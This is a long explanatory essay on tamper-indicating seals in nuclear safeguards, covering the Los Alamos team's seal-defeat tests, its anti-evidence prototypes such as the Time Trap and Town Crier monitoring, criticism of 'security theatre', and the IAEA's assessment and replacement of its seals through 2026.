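A defeat that fools a hurried inspector may not fool a careful one, so the team graded its defeats on a four-level scale. Johnston and Garcia define the levels as follows:

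1. The defeat fools an inspector who follows the usual or recommended procedure.
2. It also survives an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal.
3. It survives even if the inspector opens the seal and examines both the inside and the outside.
4. It survives state-of-the-art forensic analysis.

The team placed about 15 percent of its 289 defeats, or some 43, at level 4. Johnston and Garcia admit that this level is problematic, because nobody can rule out that some technology would detect an attack. They assigned a defeat to it when they could think of no method that would reveal it. The 15 percent figure thus reflects the attackers' judgement, and a forensic laboratory with time to study the problem might have found a method for some of these attacks. They do not say how the other 85 percent were divided among the three lower levels, so it is difficult to estimate how many defeats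 inspectors would have caught by looking harder.

### Practised attackers and absent inspectors

All the times come from attackers who had rehearsed. Johnston's 2001 article defines a "well practised" attacker as one who had recently completed at least eight full attempts and at least twelve rehearsals of the hardest parts. The attacker also had to manage three attacks in a row at reasonable speed, at least two of which would be very unlikely to be noticed under the relevant inspection procedure. For the hardest attacks, reaching this standard could take more than 50 attempts.

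A thief with one chance at a lorry may never reach that standard, but a host can, because it can practise for months if it gets enough seals. Johnston thought that few nuclear seals, if any, were unobtainable, since most were on sale or had published designs. Thibodeau's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti tamper devices* describes how a tester named Michaud asked one manufacturer for a sample and received a stack of genuine, unused seals.

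Whether an attack takes 43 seconds or two hours makes little difference to a host that is often alone with the seal. Attack time matters far more for cargo, which a thief may reach only briefly. For safeguards, it matters more whether the restored seal passes inspection, and the tests provide much weaker evidence about that.

Clients seldom paid for blind trials, in which inspectors examine a mixture of attacked and untouched seals without knowing which are which. They were usually content to hear about an attack, watch it or look at an attacked seal. Johnston defends this by arguing that a simple, quick and cheap attack does not need a highly realistic test. His argument is reasonable if the doubt is whether anyone could carry out the attack, but less convincing if it is how often an inspector would notice, because without blind trials the testers were largely judging their own work.

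When real inspectors did take part, the conditions favoured them. Johnston and Garcia report that managers often sent their best people, who were on high alert and often did not follow their everyday procedures. Yet at a symposium on security seals in California, 72 specialists in tamper detection did no better than chance when the team asked them to pick out the food and medicine packages that an undergraduate had quickly tampered with. They were judging consumer packaging, which Johnston considers poorly designed, so the trial does not measure how a trained safeguards technician would perform on a metal cap seal.

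In other ways the tests were easier on the seals than a real host would be. The team often received a single sample that it had to return undamaged, although a good assessment may use up dozens or hundreds. It had limited time and money, and it could never know whether it had found the best attack. The published times and costs therefore show what a small team could manage, which is not necessarily the least that an attack requires.

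Outsiders can't check most of this, since the team published neither its methods nor the names of the nuclear seals. A photograph in the 2001 article includes a metal cap seal, but the caption attaches no significance to the selection. Johnston thought it irresponsible to publish details of attacks, and pointed instead to open reports from Brookhaven in 1969 and Idaho in 1996 that had reached similar conclusions, and to the long record of successful forgeries of art, fossils and money. These make it plausible that seals are vulnerable, but they don't show how easily a particular IAEA seal would fail.

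### IAEA seals examined in the laboratory

An attacker who fooled the inspector on site would still have to get a metal cap seal past the laboratory in Vienna. The examination there is at least close to level 3 on the Los Alamos scale, because staff look inside the seal and have a picture of it from before an inspector fitted it.

The testers thought highly of such examinations. Johnston drew a schematic graph of how a seal's security grows with the effort its user puts in, with a sharp jump at the point where someone examines the removed seal in detail, which he said few users did. The graph is an expert's sketch, not based on measurements, but it is consistent with his remark that repairing or hiding damage works best when nobody examines the removed seal closely.

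The Vulnerability Assessment Team's *Choosing seals and using PSA seals* (2006) is just as positive about comparing images of adhesive seals. It recommends a blink comparator, which switches rapidly between the old picture and the new one so that any difference appears to flicker. The team considers adhesive seals without such a comparison useful only in special cases, such as when the owner is bluffing, the adversary is very lazy, or checking the seal is an excuse to get treaty observers into the building.

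Some attacks would get past the laboratory even with the best microscopes. If the host's staff never secured the container properly, or if someone has repaired the wire or falsified the records, the cap itself may be genuine and undamaged. The team also thought no examination could reveal the defeats at level 4. The laboratory can hardly give every seal the best forensic analysis available, because it has over 15,000 metal cap seals to verify each year, or about 60 every working day.

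In 2003, Johnston and colleagues estimated from experience that about 2 percent of inspected seals, with a range from 0.1 to 5 percent, leave doubt about whether anyone tampered with them. The causes include wear, manufacturing defects and mistakes in fitting or inspection. At 2 percent, some 300 of the seals inspected in Vienna each year would be doubtful, and inspectors could mistake an attack that left only slight marks for one of these ordinary cases. The team advised users to decide in advance what they would do about doubtful seals.

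The tests are therefore strong evidence that a quick check on site would not catch a prepared host tampering with an IAEA seal. They provide much less evidence about how often the tampering would also go undetected when the seal is examined in Vienna. They apply more directly to seals that inspectors check only on site, because nobody examines those seals again. This is especially true of electronic seals, because the inspector may trust the electronic reader too much.

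### Remedies

Johnston did not conclude that people should give up seals. About 60 percent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, and another 30 percent had more complicated ones. Argonne's version gives the second figure as 27 percent, and the 2003 slides give 58 and 30 percent.

On these figures, the team knew of no workable remedy for between 10 and 13 percent of the 393 attacks, or roughly 40 to 50. Even if each of these affected a different design, about four-fifths of the 244 designs would have had a known remedy for every attack the team demonstrated.

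Some remedies required a small change to the seal, but more often they changed how people installed and checked it. Most inspectors, for example, had no untouched seal to compare with the one they were examining. Many companies carelessly disposed of used seals, which gave counterfeiters a supply of genuine parts. Even in critical applications, inspectors commonly received no instruction beyond looking for signs of tampering. Johnston wanted them to see examples of attacked seals and, ideally, to learn how someone might attack the type they used.

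Some managers did not want to tell junior staff about the seals' weaknesses, because the staff might misuse the knowledge. Johnston thought the risk was worth taking, since a disloyal inspector could do plenty of harm without that knowledge. He expected that each side in a treaty would want its own inspectors to know the weaknesses but might not want to tell the other side.

According to the 2002 report, users almost never made the simple changes that would have improved their seals. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who were alarmed by a demonstration and asked whether there was an easy countermeasure. There usually was, but once the managers heard this, they relaxed and never introduced it. Other managers felt that accepting a recommendation would mean admitting past negligence. Manufacturers feared that advice on resisting attacks would draw attention to their products' weaknesses,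 and they often sought an assessment only after the design was final.

"Almost never" is the team's impression of its clients, not a count, and it may not describe the IAEA, which requires a favourable vulnerability assessment before it deploys new equipment, according to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*. The 60 percent is also less reassuring than it sounds. A change that blocks one attack may open the way to another, and Johnston and Garcia note that users seldom ordered a new assessment after making changes. The host needs only one attack that still works, and it may be one that the testers never found. Partly for this reason, the team also wanted anti-evidence seals, which hold a secret from the start and erase it when someone opens the container.

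## The dispute over the results and the proposal for seals that erase a secret, 2001 to 2010

The idea of an anti-evidence seal came from the Los Alamos team's explanation of its own results. A seal must detect that someone has opened the container, then keep a record of it until an inspector arrives. Johnston considered detection the easier task. The record may be a cut wire, a torn label or an entry in an electronic log, but it stays in the host's building for weeks or months. In that time the host can hide it, erase it, or replace the seal with a counterfeit. In many of the most effective attacks, the seal detects the entry and the attacker then removes the evidence, according to *The “Town Crier” Approach to Monitoring* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002).

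This explanation does not fit every attack the team had catalogued. Someone who picks a seal leaves no record to erase, because the seal never registered the opening. Johnston notes that picking works on a surprising number of seals. A seal that the host's staff never closed properly has nothing to record either. Storing the record more safely would not stop these attacks unless the new seal also detected entry better.

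### The Time Trap

An anti-evidence seal holds a secret for as long as the container stays closed, instead of storing evidence after it is opened. The inspector puts the secret in the seal at the start, and opening the container erases it. If the secret is missing or wrong at the next inspection, someone has opened the container. The host has no damage to repair and no alarm to delete, and a perfect copy of the hardware is useless without the secret. Inspectors use a new secret each time, so they need to protect each one only while the seal is in use.

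The team's best-known prototype, the Time Trap, contained less than $8 worth of parts. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* sets out how to use it:

1. The inspector switches the seal on and presses a button. The seal derives a random key, a number from 1 to 65,535, from the exact microsecond of the press. She writes the key down.
2. She starts a countdown, puts the seal inside the container and closes the lid before the countdown ends.
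3. Every minute, the seal computes a two-letter code from the key and the time. It uses a hash function, which scrambles numbers in a way that is hard to reverse. The display stays blank.
4. When a sensor detects light, the seal erases the key within microseconds and parts of the formula within milliseconds. The display then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.
5. The inspector checks that the displayed time is correct to within a minute or so, and that the code matches the key and the time.

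The seal reacts the same way whoever opens the container. Suppose the host opens it on Tuesday at 14:00 and the inspector opens it on Friday at 10:00. She finds Tuesday's time on the display. To deceive her, the host would need a seal that shows Friday's time with Friday's code. Tuesday's code, though genuine, is no help with this, and the seal no longer contains the key for computing Friday's.

Johnston illustrates the calculation with a simplified formula. If the key is 97,216 and the time is 10:30, the seal divides 97,216 by 1,030 and drops the remainder, which gives 94. It then keeps subtracting 26 until the number is 26 or less. The result is 16, so the display shows P, the sixteenth letter. A real seal needs a better formula, because this one gives P again at 10:31.

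### The odds of guessing the code

Johnston, Warner and colleagues explain in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* that the prototype's two-letter code used only 13 letters, chosen so that people would not confuse them with one another or with digits. That leaves 169 possible pairs and a 0.59 percent chance of guessing correctly. If the code could use all 26 letters and every pair were equally likely, the chance would be 1 in 676. A two-byte secret would reduce it to 1 in 65,536, and a four-byte secret to 1 in 4.3 billion.

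A longer code would help only up to a point, since a seal with 65,535 possible keys cannot reduce the host's chance of guessing correctly below 1 in 65,535. The host also sees a code when it opens the container. About 400 keys produce the same code at any given time, so a host that knew the formula could narrow the key down to those 400. The team puts the chance of then picking the right key at 0.25 percent. But the host needs only the right code, and it could choose the code that the largest number of those 400 keys would produce. Its chance would then be somewhat better than 1 in 169.

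Even these modest odds may deter a host that has to open several containers, because a single wrong code would reveal the tampering. To take a significant quantity of plutonium from four 2-kilogram cans, each with its own Time Trap, the host would have to guess correctly four times. At 1 in 169 for each guess, the chance of guessing all four is about 1 in 816 million.

The team's other prototypes mostly worked with passwords. The inspector has to enter or transmit a password before the seal reveals its secret, while a wrong password erases the secret and produces a false answer. The odds varied widely:

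| Prototype | Cost of parts | Secret | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Trap | $8 | Two-letter code for the minute of opening | 1 in 169 |
| Blinking Lights Seal | $5 | Two digits shown by flashing lights | 1 in 25 |
| Talking Truck Cargo Seal | $20, plus $45 for the reader | One of 135 spoken company slogans | 1 in 135 |
| Talking Truck, food version | not given | Three foods in order, from a list of 256 | about 1 in 17 million |

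Johnston used slogans because he thought that automatic readers distracted inspectors from looking at the container, and he found that a spoken phrase did not.

### Checking that the inspector looked

Inspecting seals is tedious, and some inspectors report checks they never made. The US Navy's old word for this is "gundecking". An inspector can report that an ordinary seal is intact without leaving her office. If the seal is a Time Trap, headquarters can keep the key and ask her to report the displayed time and code. She can get the right code only by opening the container and reading the display, so a correct report shows that she did the inspection.

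The inspector can even send the report over an open telephone line. Anyone who altered it would almost certainly make a correct code wrong, and could make a wrong code correct only by luck. However, the method can show whether the inspector examined the seal only if she does not have the key. If she fitted the seal herself and wrote down the key, she can compute a suitable code at her desk without examining the seal.

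### Town Crier monitoring

A burglar alarm avoids storing evidence by reporting an entry at once, but an intruder can block the signal. To guard against this, headquarters can query the alarm regularly, which requires two-way communication and usually encryption. A host may object to both, because it cannot be sure what foreign equipment is sending out of its plant.

Johnston and colleagues proposed sending an all-clear signal instead of an alarm. They named the method after the town crier, who called out the hour and "All's well", and whose silence meant trouble. Before monitoring begins, the inspectors load a long list of random values into the device and keep a copy. As long as its sensors detect nothing, the device sends the next value on the list, typically once a second, and a computer at headquarters compares it with the copy. If someone enters, the device erases the list. Headquarters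 treats a missing or incorrect value as a sign of intrusion.

The list is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message it protects. If its owners keep it secret and never reuse it, nobody can break the code, however much computing power they have. One-time pads are usually impractical because they are so long, but an all-clear signal contains very little information. A year of monitoring needs 4 megabytes at one bit per second, or 32 megabytes at one byte per second. At the higher rate, an intruder without the list would have a 1 in 256 chance of guessing each byte correctly. After five seconds, the chance of having guessed every byte correctly would be about 1 in a trillion, and the intruder would have to keep guessing until the inspectors came back.

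The method also addressed a problem in treaty monitoring, where the host and the inspectors each distrust equipment that the other supplies. Under the Town Crier proposal, the host would build the device and the inspectors would supply only the list. Such a small signal would leave little room for smuggling out secrets. To guard against hidden features, the host would present several copies of the device, and the inspectors would choose at random which to install and which to take home and dismantle. If the host had rigged one copy out of ten, the inspectors would have a 1 in 10 chance of installing it. They could still discover the fraud when they dismantled the installed device at the end, if they knew what to look for.

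The team briefly demonstrated the idea in a storage building at Pantex, the American nuclear weapons plant in Texas. They later built a prototype for a truck from two notebook computers and some inexpensive sensors, several of them made for school science lessons. Over 171 hours, only one of 616,322 all-clear signals failed to arrive, and there were no false alarms. The system detected all 16 intrusions in the main trials and another 30 in short tests. But the truck was moving for only about three of the 171 hours, and the radio reached only 50 metres. The intruders just entered the cargo area, without attempting a subtle attack. Johnston and colleagues did not consider the prototype ready for practical use.

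The main drawback is that the signal must be very reliable. If it is lost for longer than an attack would take, headquarters has to assume an intrusion. A host could exploit this by letting innocent interruptions become so common that inspectors stopped responding to them. The signal also does not indicate what set off the sensors. Inspectors can look at the stored sensor data later, but by then they have reason to doubt it.

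### Keeping the secret and erasing it in time

Both methods require inspectors to protect a secret instead of evidence of an opening. The Time Trap's key appears on a display, someone writes it down, and headquarters may store it. A host that obtained the key from a notebook, a computer or a bribed employee could compute the right code for any minute. It could then put a false seal in the container, and the inspector would find nothing wrong.

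The secret is especially vulnerable when the host's employees fit the seal and inspectors only watch. In 2005, Johnston and colleagues argued that anti-evidence seals could largely solve this problem, since a seal that an employee had secretly swapped would not hold the right secret. This works if the inspectors can set the secret where the host cannot see it, but they would also have to trust a device that the host had wanted to examine before letting it into the plant.

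The seal must also erase its secret before an intruder can read it. Erasure takes microseconds, but it starts only when a sensor responds. The basic Time Trap monitored light, temperature and battery voltage. It could take up to 14 additional sensors, which it read in an unpredictable order. If every sensor missed an entry, the secret would survive and the inspector would later read a correct code. She would probably trust that code more than an unbroken wire, although it would be just as misleading.

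Sensitive sensors also raise more false alarms. The Time Trap erases its key if the battery runs low, because an attacker might interfere with the power supply. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that no electronic seal can reliably distinguish battery failure from tampering. An erased key leaves the inspector with less to examine than a broken wire, which may show how it broke, so an honest host with a faulty seal would depend on her measuring the material again.

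The idea differed less from existing seals than its name suggests. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco noted in 2002 that conventional electronic seals often deleted their encryption keys when they detected tampering. They argued that those keys were less secure than a stored number the seal never transmitted, because the encrypted data that conventional seals sent out could help a codebreaker. This difference matters if the cipher is weak, but designers of good ciphers assume that opponents will see plenty of encrypted data.

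The team was also cautious about relying on break-ins being detected. *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) proposed another cipher based on the one-time pad. It would give unbreakable protection until someone broke into the monitoring equipment, even if nobody noticed the break-in, but only "good" security afterwards.

By 2006 the team had devised more than 20 new seals, many of them at least partly based on anti-evidence, but had taken only four beyond proof of principle. It rated the Time Trap's security as high but called its ratings speculation because none of the seals was fully developed. Its published descriptions mention no attempt by another laboratory to defeat the prototypes. The team had defeated many seals that other designers were confident in, so its own ratings are weak evidence that the new seals would have survived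 a determined attack.

### Johnston's criticisms of safeguards institutions

Johnston blamed institutions as well as hardware. In 2005 he and his colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its employees, before or after hiring them, including inspectors and the staff who process and interpret their findings. They worried that the inspector's job might attract people who wanted to exploit its diplomatic privileges and frequent travel, and thought that a compromised inspector could undermine confidence in the agency's judgements. Anti-evidence seals would make screening more important, because staff would handle secrets that a host could use immediately.

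Johnston and colleagues listed the objections they expected and said that none removed the need for checks. Some objections were that screening is expensive, that European rules may discourage it, and that countries have different ideas of privacy. Others were that the IAEA already considers applicants' reputations, that nobody can judge loyalty with much precision, and that inspectors usually have an escort inside a plant. The escort is little protection against a bribed inspector, since the host that pays the bribe also provides the escort. The doubts about precision are more serious. Johnston and colleagues themselves called the polygraph tests used by American agencies highly dubious, and thought that treating employees well was probably the best protection against disloyalty.

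By 2010 Johnston, now at Argonne, had widened his criticism. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, written with Jon Warner, borrows the security writer Bruce Schneier's term for measures that look protective but do little to stop an attacker. Johnston and Warner concluded that most seal programmes they had studied, nuclear and non-nuclear, were largely security theatre. They repeated the team's complaint about assessments that come too late, and added that organisations promoting weak technology tended to ignore, ostracise or retaliate against people who questioned it.

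Johnston and Warner turned these complaints into a list of 25 warning signs. They judged that 16 of them, or 64 percent, often applied to nuclear seal programmes. Information barriers, which are meant to confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design, scored 68 percent. The rule that two people must be present during sensitive nuclear work scored 24 percent.

Johnston and Warner drew up the list from their own experience and did the scoring themselves, so the scores are not independent evidence. They acknowledge that some of the signs also fit effective technology. Two of the signs, enthusiasm among developers and a lack of scrutiny by outside attackers, could apply to the Time Trap. Johnston and Warner name no case of retaliation at the IAEA, and both the IAEA and Euratom had used the Los Alamos team's services, so the agencies had not simply shut the critics out.

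Johnston and Warner also conceded that security for show can be useful. It can build trust between states or serve as a stopgap while negotiators work on something better. Perhaps most importantly, it can give inspectors a reason to enter a plant, where their informal observations may be more valuable than the seals. Johnston and Warner objected to governments mistaking the show for real security or preferring it.

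### Replies from the safeguards community

The safeguards profession had ample opportunity to respond to Johnston's criticisms. Johnston, Garcia and colleagues (2003) presented both anti-evidence and Town Crier monitoring in *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security*, a paper given at the annual meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, the profession's main society. Yet the IAEA is not known to have answered the criticisms point by point.

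Pierce Corden and David Hafemeister, two physicists with long careers in arms control, later gave the clearest direct reply. They had written about verification in the magazine *Physics Today*, and Johnston (2014) called them too optimistic in a letter to the magazine, *Challenges in national nuclear security need specific, viable solutions*. He said he had seen no evidence that current tags and seals were useful beyond security theatre, and he repeated that the IAEA did no meaningful background checks.

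Corden and Hafemeister (2014), replying under the same title, agreed that inspectors must take considerable care over attempts to defeat seals and that more research was important. But they wrote that tags and seals "cannot stand alone in a verification system", and that giving a seal several identifying features makes it more robust. They added that some member states might find complex seals hard to accept, and that the United States could not impose higher standards and would have to work for them within the IAEA. They did not answer the charge about background checks.

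Their strongest reply is that seals do not stand alone, so a host that defeats one may still have to deceive a camera or survive a new measurement. This does not show that the seals themselves are sound. It also assumes that the other measures would not fail along with them, and Johnston and Warner listed reliance on multiple layers as a warning sign. The point about acceptance has some force against the Time Trap, since a host might be wary of a foreign microprocessor inside its container. Town Crier monitoring was partly a response to that concern.

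Johnston's 2014 letter also went further than his own earlier findings, which had allowed that seals could be useful if people used them well. His evidence that seals are easy to defeat was much stronger than his evidence that they are useless. Even the evidence on defeats had limits, since Los Alamos reported in 2006 that rigorous blind tests had confirmed only 7 percent of its 393 attacks. For another 34 percent, the team had no user or application available for a test and relied on its experience alone.

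The IAEA can answer the complaint about late testing by pointing to the assessment it requires before deployment, though this does not by itself ensure that testers see a design early enough to change it. On hostility to bad news, Johnston and Maerli themselves suggested in 2003 that blind rule-following was much less of a concern at the IAEA than in American domestic security, because the agency faces scrutiny from many countries and hires inspectors specifically to find problems.

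### Whether inspectorates adopted the new seals

No treaty inspectorate is known to have adopted an anti-evidence seal. Los Alamos National Laboratory blamed the slow progress on a lack of money and interest, and complained in 2006 that the US Department of Energy had pursued no significant new seal development since 1993. In 2014, Johnston wrote to *Physics Today* that he still saw remarkably little innovative research.

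Later developers tried to make evidence of tampering harder to remove instead of replacing it with a secret. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, reports that Sandia has built a prototype from materials that "bruise" when someone tampers with them. The IAEA chose a new seal with no battery or electronics, whose etched patterns are supposed to make it impossible to copy or replace undetected. Such a seal cannot give a false alarm because of a dead battery, but its security still depends on whether a host can repair or reproduce what the inspector sees.

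## How the IAEA tests and replaces its seals, 1998 to 2026

Before the IAEA deploys a new sealing system, testers must look for weaknesses and give the system a positive vulnerability assessment. The agency does not rely on the designer's claim that a host cannot repair or copy the seal. Since the late 1990s it has been replacing its electronic seals, its cameras and the metal cap seal, which it had used for more than half a century.

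### Approval before deployment

The IAEA depends on its member states for much of its new equipment. Its regular budget pays for core work such as inspections, while development relies heavily on voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). In the United States, when the IAEA identifies a need, an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory passes the request to the national laboratories and some companies, according to Haddal, Blair and Finch in *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)*. They propose designs, and the successful team gets a contract to build one. The IAEA must then authorise the device before inspectors use it routinely, and the vulnerability assessment is one of many requirements for authorisation.

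Developing and certifying a new seal takes years. In November 2007 the IAEA asked for a low-cost electronic seal that could report by radio from large groups of spent-fuel casks. Sandia developed one, and in 2016, nearly nine years after the request, Haddal and colleagues wrote that it had passed certification and would soon enter service.

Testers may examine a device before engineers have built the final version. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022) describes a plan for a short-range radar that would detect someone entering a small room or reaching into an equipment cabinet. Experts would first compare a mock-up with a laser system the agency already had. Brookhaven would build the proper test system only if the radar worked well and passed a vulnerability review. The IAEA can also authorise equipment in stages. The laser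 system had provisional authorisation and was installed at an Argentine reactor while trials continued in Belgium and Germany.

A positive assessment probably means that the testers found no attack that they or the agency considered disqualifying, given how inspectors would use the seal. It can hardly mean that nobody could defeat the seal, since the Los Alamos team had found a way to defeat every design it studied. The IAEA is not known to publish these assessments or the standard a seal has to meet. This secrecy is understandable, because a full report could help a host defeat the seal, but it means outsiders cannot judge how demanding the test is.

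Haddal and colleagues describe Sandia's seal assessments as rigorous and independent, and say the laboratory has several decades of experience with them. But Sandia also designs seals, so it can be independent only when it tests seals it did not design.

### Testers on the design team

Testing a seal at the end of development can be too late to be useful. By then member states have spent money and IAEA staff have spent time on it, and if the seal fails, the result may be an expensive redesign or no seal at all. The people in charge are also under pressure to accept a weakness they would have removed from an early design.

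In 1998 the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested involving testers in the design stage. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* describes this approach, in which a team of testers from the public sector joins the designers as early as possible and returns often. The designers can then change a material or a closure before they have built everything else around it. The IAEA obtained an improved adhesive seal, the VOID-3, this way.

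The method delays deployment and always adds cost, but it saves money only if the testers find something that would otherwise have caused trouble later. The extra spending seems harder to justify for a cheap adhesive label that protects something for a day at most than for an electronic seal that may stay in service for decades. But a label is simple enough to make a good first trial of the method.

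Early testing also weakens the testers' independence, because those who helped choose a closure may be as slow as its designers to see its flaws. The American tag programme had avoided this problem by having a second laboratory attack each design. An early assessment can reduce the number of unexpected flaws found in such a test, but it is a poor substitute for one.

An R. Johnston, presumably the head of the Los Alamos team, wrote the 2010 paper on the method with four others, including Victor Kravtchenko and Bernard Wishard, who later worked at the IAEA on replacing the metal cap seal. Early testing directly addressed Johnston's complaint about late assessments. If he is the same man, he was working with the agency's future seal specialists at about the time he called most seal programmes security theatre. His involvement does not show that the IAEA adopted early testing because of Los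 Alamos, since the paper credits the idea to Moscow.

### From VACOSS to EOSS and AUAS

The IAEA's second main electronic seal was the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS). Like the older VACOSS, it monitors a fibre-optic loop and logs each opening. Cryptographic keys protect its data. Sandia's two-day course in Japan on the seal covered these keys and the steps an operator's own staff follow to fit it.

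Sandia assessed EOSS for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s. Haddal and colleagues mention the assessment in one sentence and do not report its findings. The IAEA went on to use EOSS widely, so the testers presumably found nothing that it considered disqualifying. Haddal and colleagues also give no reason for replacing VACOSS. It was a 1970s design, so ageing electronics are a plausible explanation, but this is a guess.

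By 2016 the seal's age had become a concern. In *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, Smartt, Brotz and colleagues examined the seal's use in German reactors from normal operation through decommissioning. They identified possible upgrades and advised the IAEA and Euratom on keeping the seal reliable and usable for another decade.

The agency has since begun to replace it. In October 2024 the IAEA invited companies to bid for work on a new electronic seal, in a notice titled *Testing and assembly of Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS)*. By the middle of 2025 the AUAS was in use at eight facilities in four states, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency had also finished designing a wireless version.

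The 2025 report gives no reason for this change either. Frequent breakdowns are an unlikely cause, because the agency's electronic seals, cameras and other installed systems had an availability above 99.9 percent, according to the same report. The word "asymmetric" in the name suggests public-key cryptography, in which the seal signs its records with a secret key and the reader needs only a public key to check them. If so, a host that took apart an inspector's reader would not find the key needed to forge a seal's records, as it might with older methods that use the same key at both ends.

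About 25 years passed between Sandia's assessment of the EOSS seal and the arrival of the seal's successor. Microscopes, chip-testing equipment and computers improved in that time. Unless testers repeated it, an assessment from the 1990s is weak evidence about what a state's laboratory could do to the same seal in 2024. The IAEA may have ordered later assessments without announcing them.

### Several layers of protection for cameras

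The IAEA has replaced its surveillance cameras on a more regular schedule. By mid-2025 it had almost finished moving to cameras built around two standard modules. It said it was making the change because the older systems were reaching the end of their working lives.

These cameras have several kinds of protection because a host could interfere with them in several ways. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) mentions the cameras' data security systems and the long-lasting batteries that keep them running without interruption. Inspectors also seal the cameras. Haddal and colleagues list authentication, encryption and tamper-indicating functions among the features Sandia has helped build into safeguards equipment. Authentication attaches a code to each image, so a changed or substituted file fails the check. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data, which protects the operator's secrets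 as well as the inspectors'.

A camera will still sign its pictures if someone puts a false scene in front of the lens. Haddal and colleagues acknowledge that conventional authentication cannot detect such a substitution. From 2014 Sandia studied a remedy for cameras that have to watch dangerous areas from several metres away. Inspectors would control small lights that changed in colour, position and timing, and a genuine live picture would have to show the same changes. In 2016 this was still research, and a prototype needed further funding.

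The IAEA started planning its next generation of cameras long before it had finished installing the current one. In January 2022 it was collecting requirements for a successor it expected to need after 2028, and it planned a workshop to compare the available technologies. In January 2026 the new cameras were among 17 capabilities for which the agency most wanted outside support. It was interested in cameras that could work in any climate and in surveillance that did not depend on visible images.

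### The search for a new metal cap seal

The metal cap seal was harder to replace because it was cheap and familiar. Heidi Smartt, who leads Sandia's work on new loop seals, told NEI Magazine that the material in each seal cost perhaps a dollar. A COBRA seal, which inspectors can check on site, cost about a hundred dollars, and some electronic seals cost a few thousand.

The main expense of the metal cap seal came after inspectors removed it. Smartt estimated that the IAEA needed about two staff to examine the returned seals. They looked at and felt each seal for anything unusual, a test she considered relatively subjective. Two people sharing 15,000 seals a year would have had about 15 minutes for each.

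*The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by IAEA staff, describes the difficulty of replacing a seal "ingrained into the culture of Safeguards". The replacement had to balance cost, security and ease of use. It also had to be acceptable for joint use, in which the IAEA shares equipment with national or regional inspectorates. Enders and colleagues hoped for quicker results and perhaps lower costs from the replacement.

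In 2020 the IAEA invited anyone with a suitable material or technology to send a written proposal by 27 July, and said it might request prototypes later. It called the existing seal simple, robust and reliable. It asked whether inspectors could authenticate a seal without breaking it and taking it to Vienna, and whether new materials could make tampering more obvious.

The invitation came with a draft list of about 40 requirements. Inspectors should be able to check the seal in place and fit it with few tools. Each seal needed an identity that nobody could reproduce, and its body had to show signs of any tampering. The seal also had to survive a fall of 1.2 metres and a person stepping on it, and to grip its wire against a steady pull of 30 kilograms.

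By then the agency had wanted a new seal for years, according to *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023). Sandia and another American laboratory had been working since 2011 on a ceramic seal that they thought might replace the metal one. It had a brittle body, fluorescent coatings and built-in electronics, and came with a handheld reader. The IAEA eventually chose its own design.

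### Checking the FVPS on site

The agency demonstrated the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS) to member states at its General Conference in September 2022, and again at its safeguards symposium that autumn. The seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, and is about the size of a coin. An inspector fits it without tools, and it needs no maintenance.

When the inspector attaches a seal, she takes three reference photographs of it using a handheld device with a special lens and light, and enters its location. The device also records who fitted the seal and when, which staff used to do by hand, and the information goes to headquarters. At a later visit, she photographs the seal again with the same kind of device and compares the two sets of pictures. Patterns etched into the seal's parts identify it, and other features are meant to reveal tampering.

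An immediate result is useful for security as well as convenience. If the seal looks wrong, the inspector can ask for a new measurement before she leaves the container. With a metal cap seal, she had to wait for the result from Vienna.

But an on-site check loses the protection of examining the seal in a laboratory, out of the host's reach. It depends on a portable reader, its software and what its lens can capture, so it is more exposed to attacks on the reader and its data.

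The IAEA said in 2022 that on-site checks would remove the need to send seals back to headquarters in Vienna. By 2025 it said only that they reduced this need. The difference may just be wording, but it would be sensible to keep examining some seals in Vienna. If a host could not know which seals would be examined there, it would have to make every defeat good enough to escape detection in the laboratory.

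Each inspection used up a metal cap seal, so the host faced a new one after every visit. An FVPS can stay on the same container through repeated checks. Unless inspectors replace it periodically anyway, the host will have longer to study and work on that particular seal.

The IAEA calls the new seal more secure. Its public descriptions mention trials in field conditions and "extreme situations", but no results from attempts to defeat the seal. The agency's rules required a positive vulnerability assessment, so there probably was one. The seal's resistance to copying depends on whether its etched patterns are random, as Tolk had recommended for tags, or follow a set design.

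The IAEA most often cites efficiency as the reason for the change. According to the agency, Joel Hoyt, the project's manager, said at the 2022 demonstration that the purpose was to streamline checking and reporting. The IAEA also mentions better security and clearer signs of tampering, but none of its explanations cites a known defeat of the metal cap seal or the Los Alamos test results. The tests may have influenced the people involved, especially if they had worked with Johnston, but there is no direct evidence that the tests prompted the replacement.

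### How far the replacement has gone

By 2022 the agency had made enough of the new seals for pilot use. It planned to expand their use from 2023 and eventually replace every metal cap seal. In its August 2025 report, the agency says that the FVPS "continues to gradually replace" the old seal, but gives no number or completion date.

No later figure has appeared. At its next safeguards symposium, in November 2026, the IAEA showed a video with its totals for 2025. Inspectors had verified more than 24,000 seals that year, down from 27,900 in 2021, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). This total covers all seal types, so it does not show how many were FVPS. The evidence shows only that the replacement was under way in mid-2025 and that nobody had announced its completion by late 2026.

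The order in which the IAEA replaces its seals matters as much as the number it replaces, because a host that can defeat the old seal can still do so wherever it remains in use. Starting with plutonium stores would remove the most dangerous opportunities first. The IAEA has not said whether it did this.

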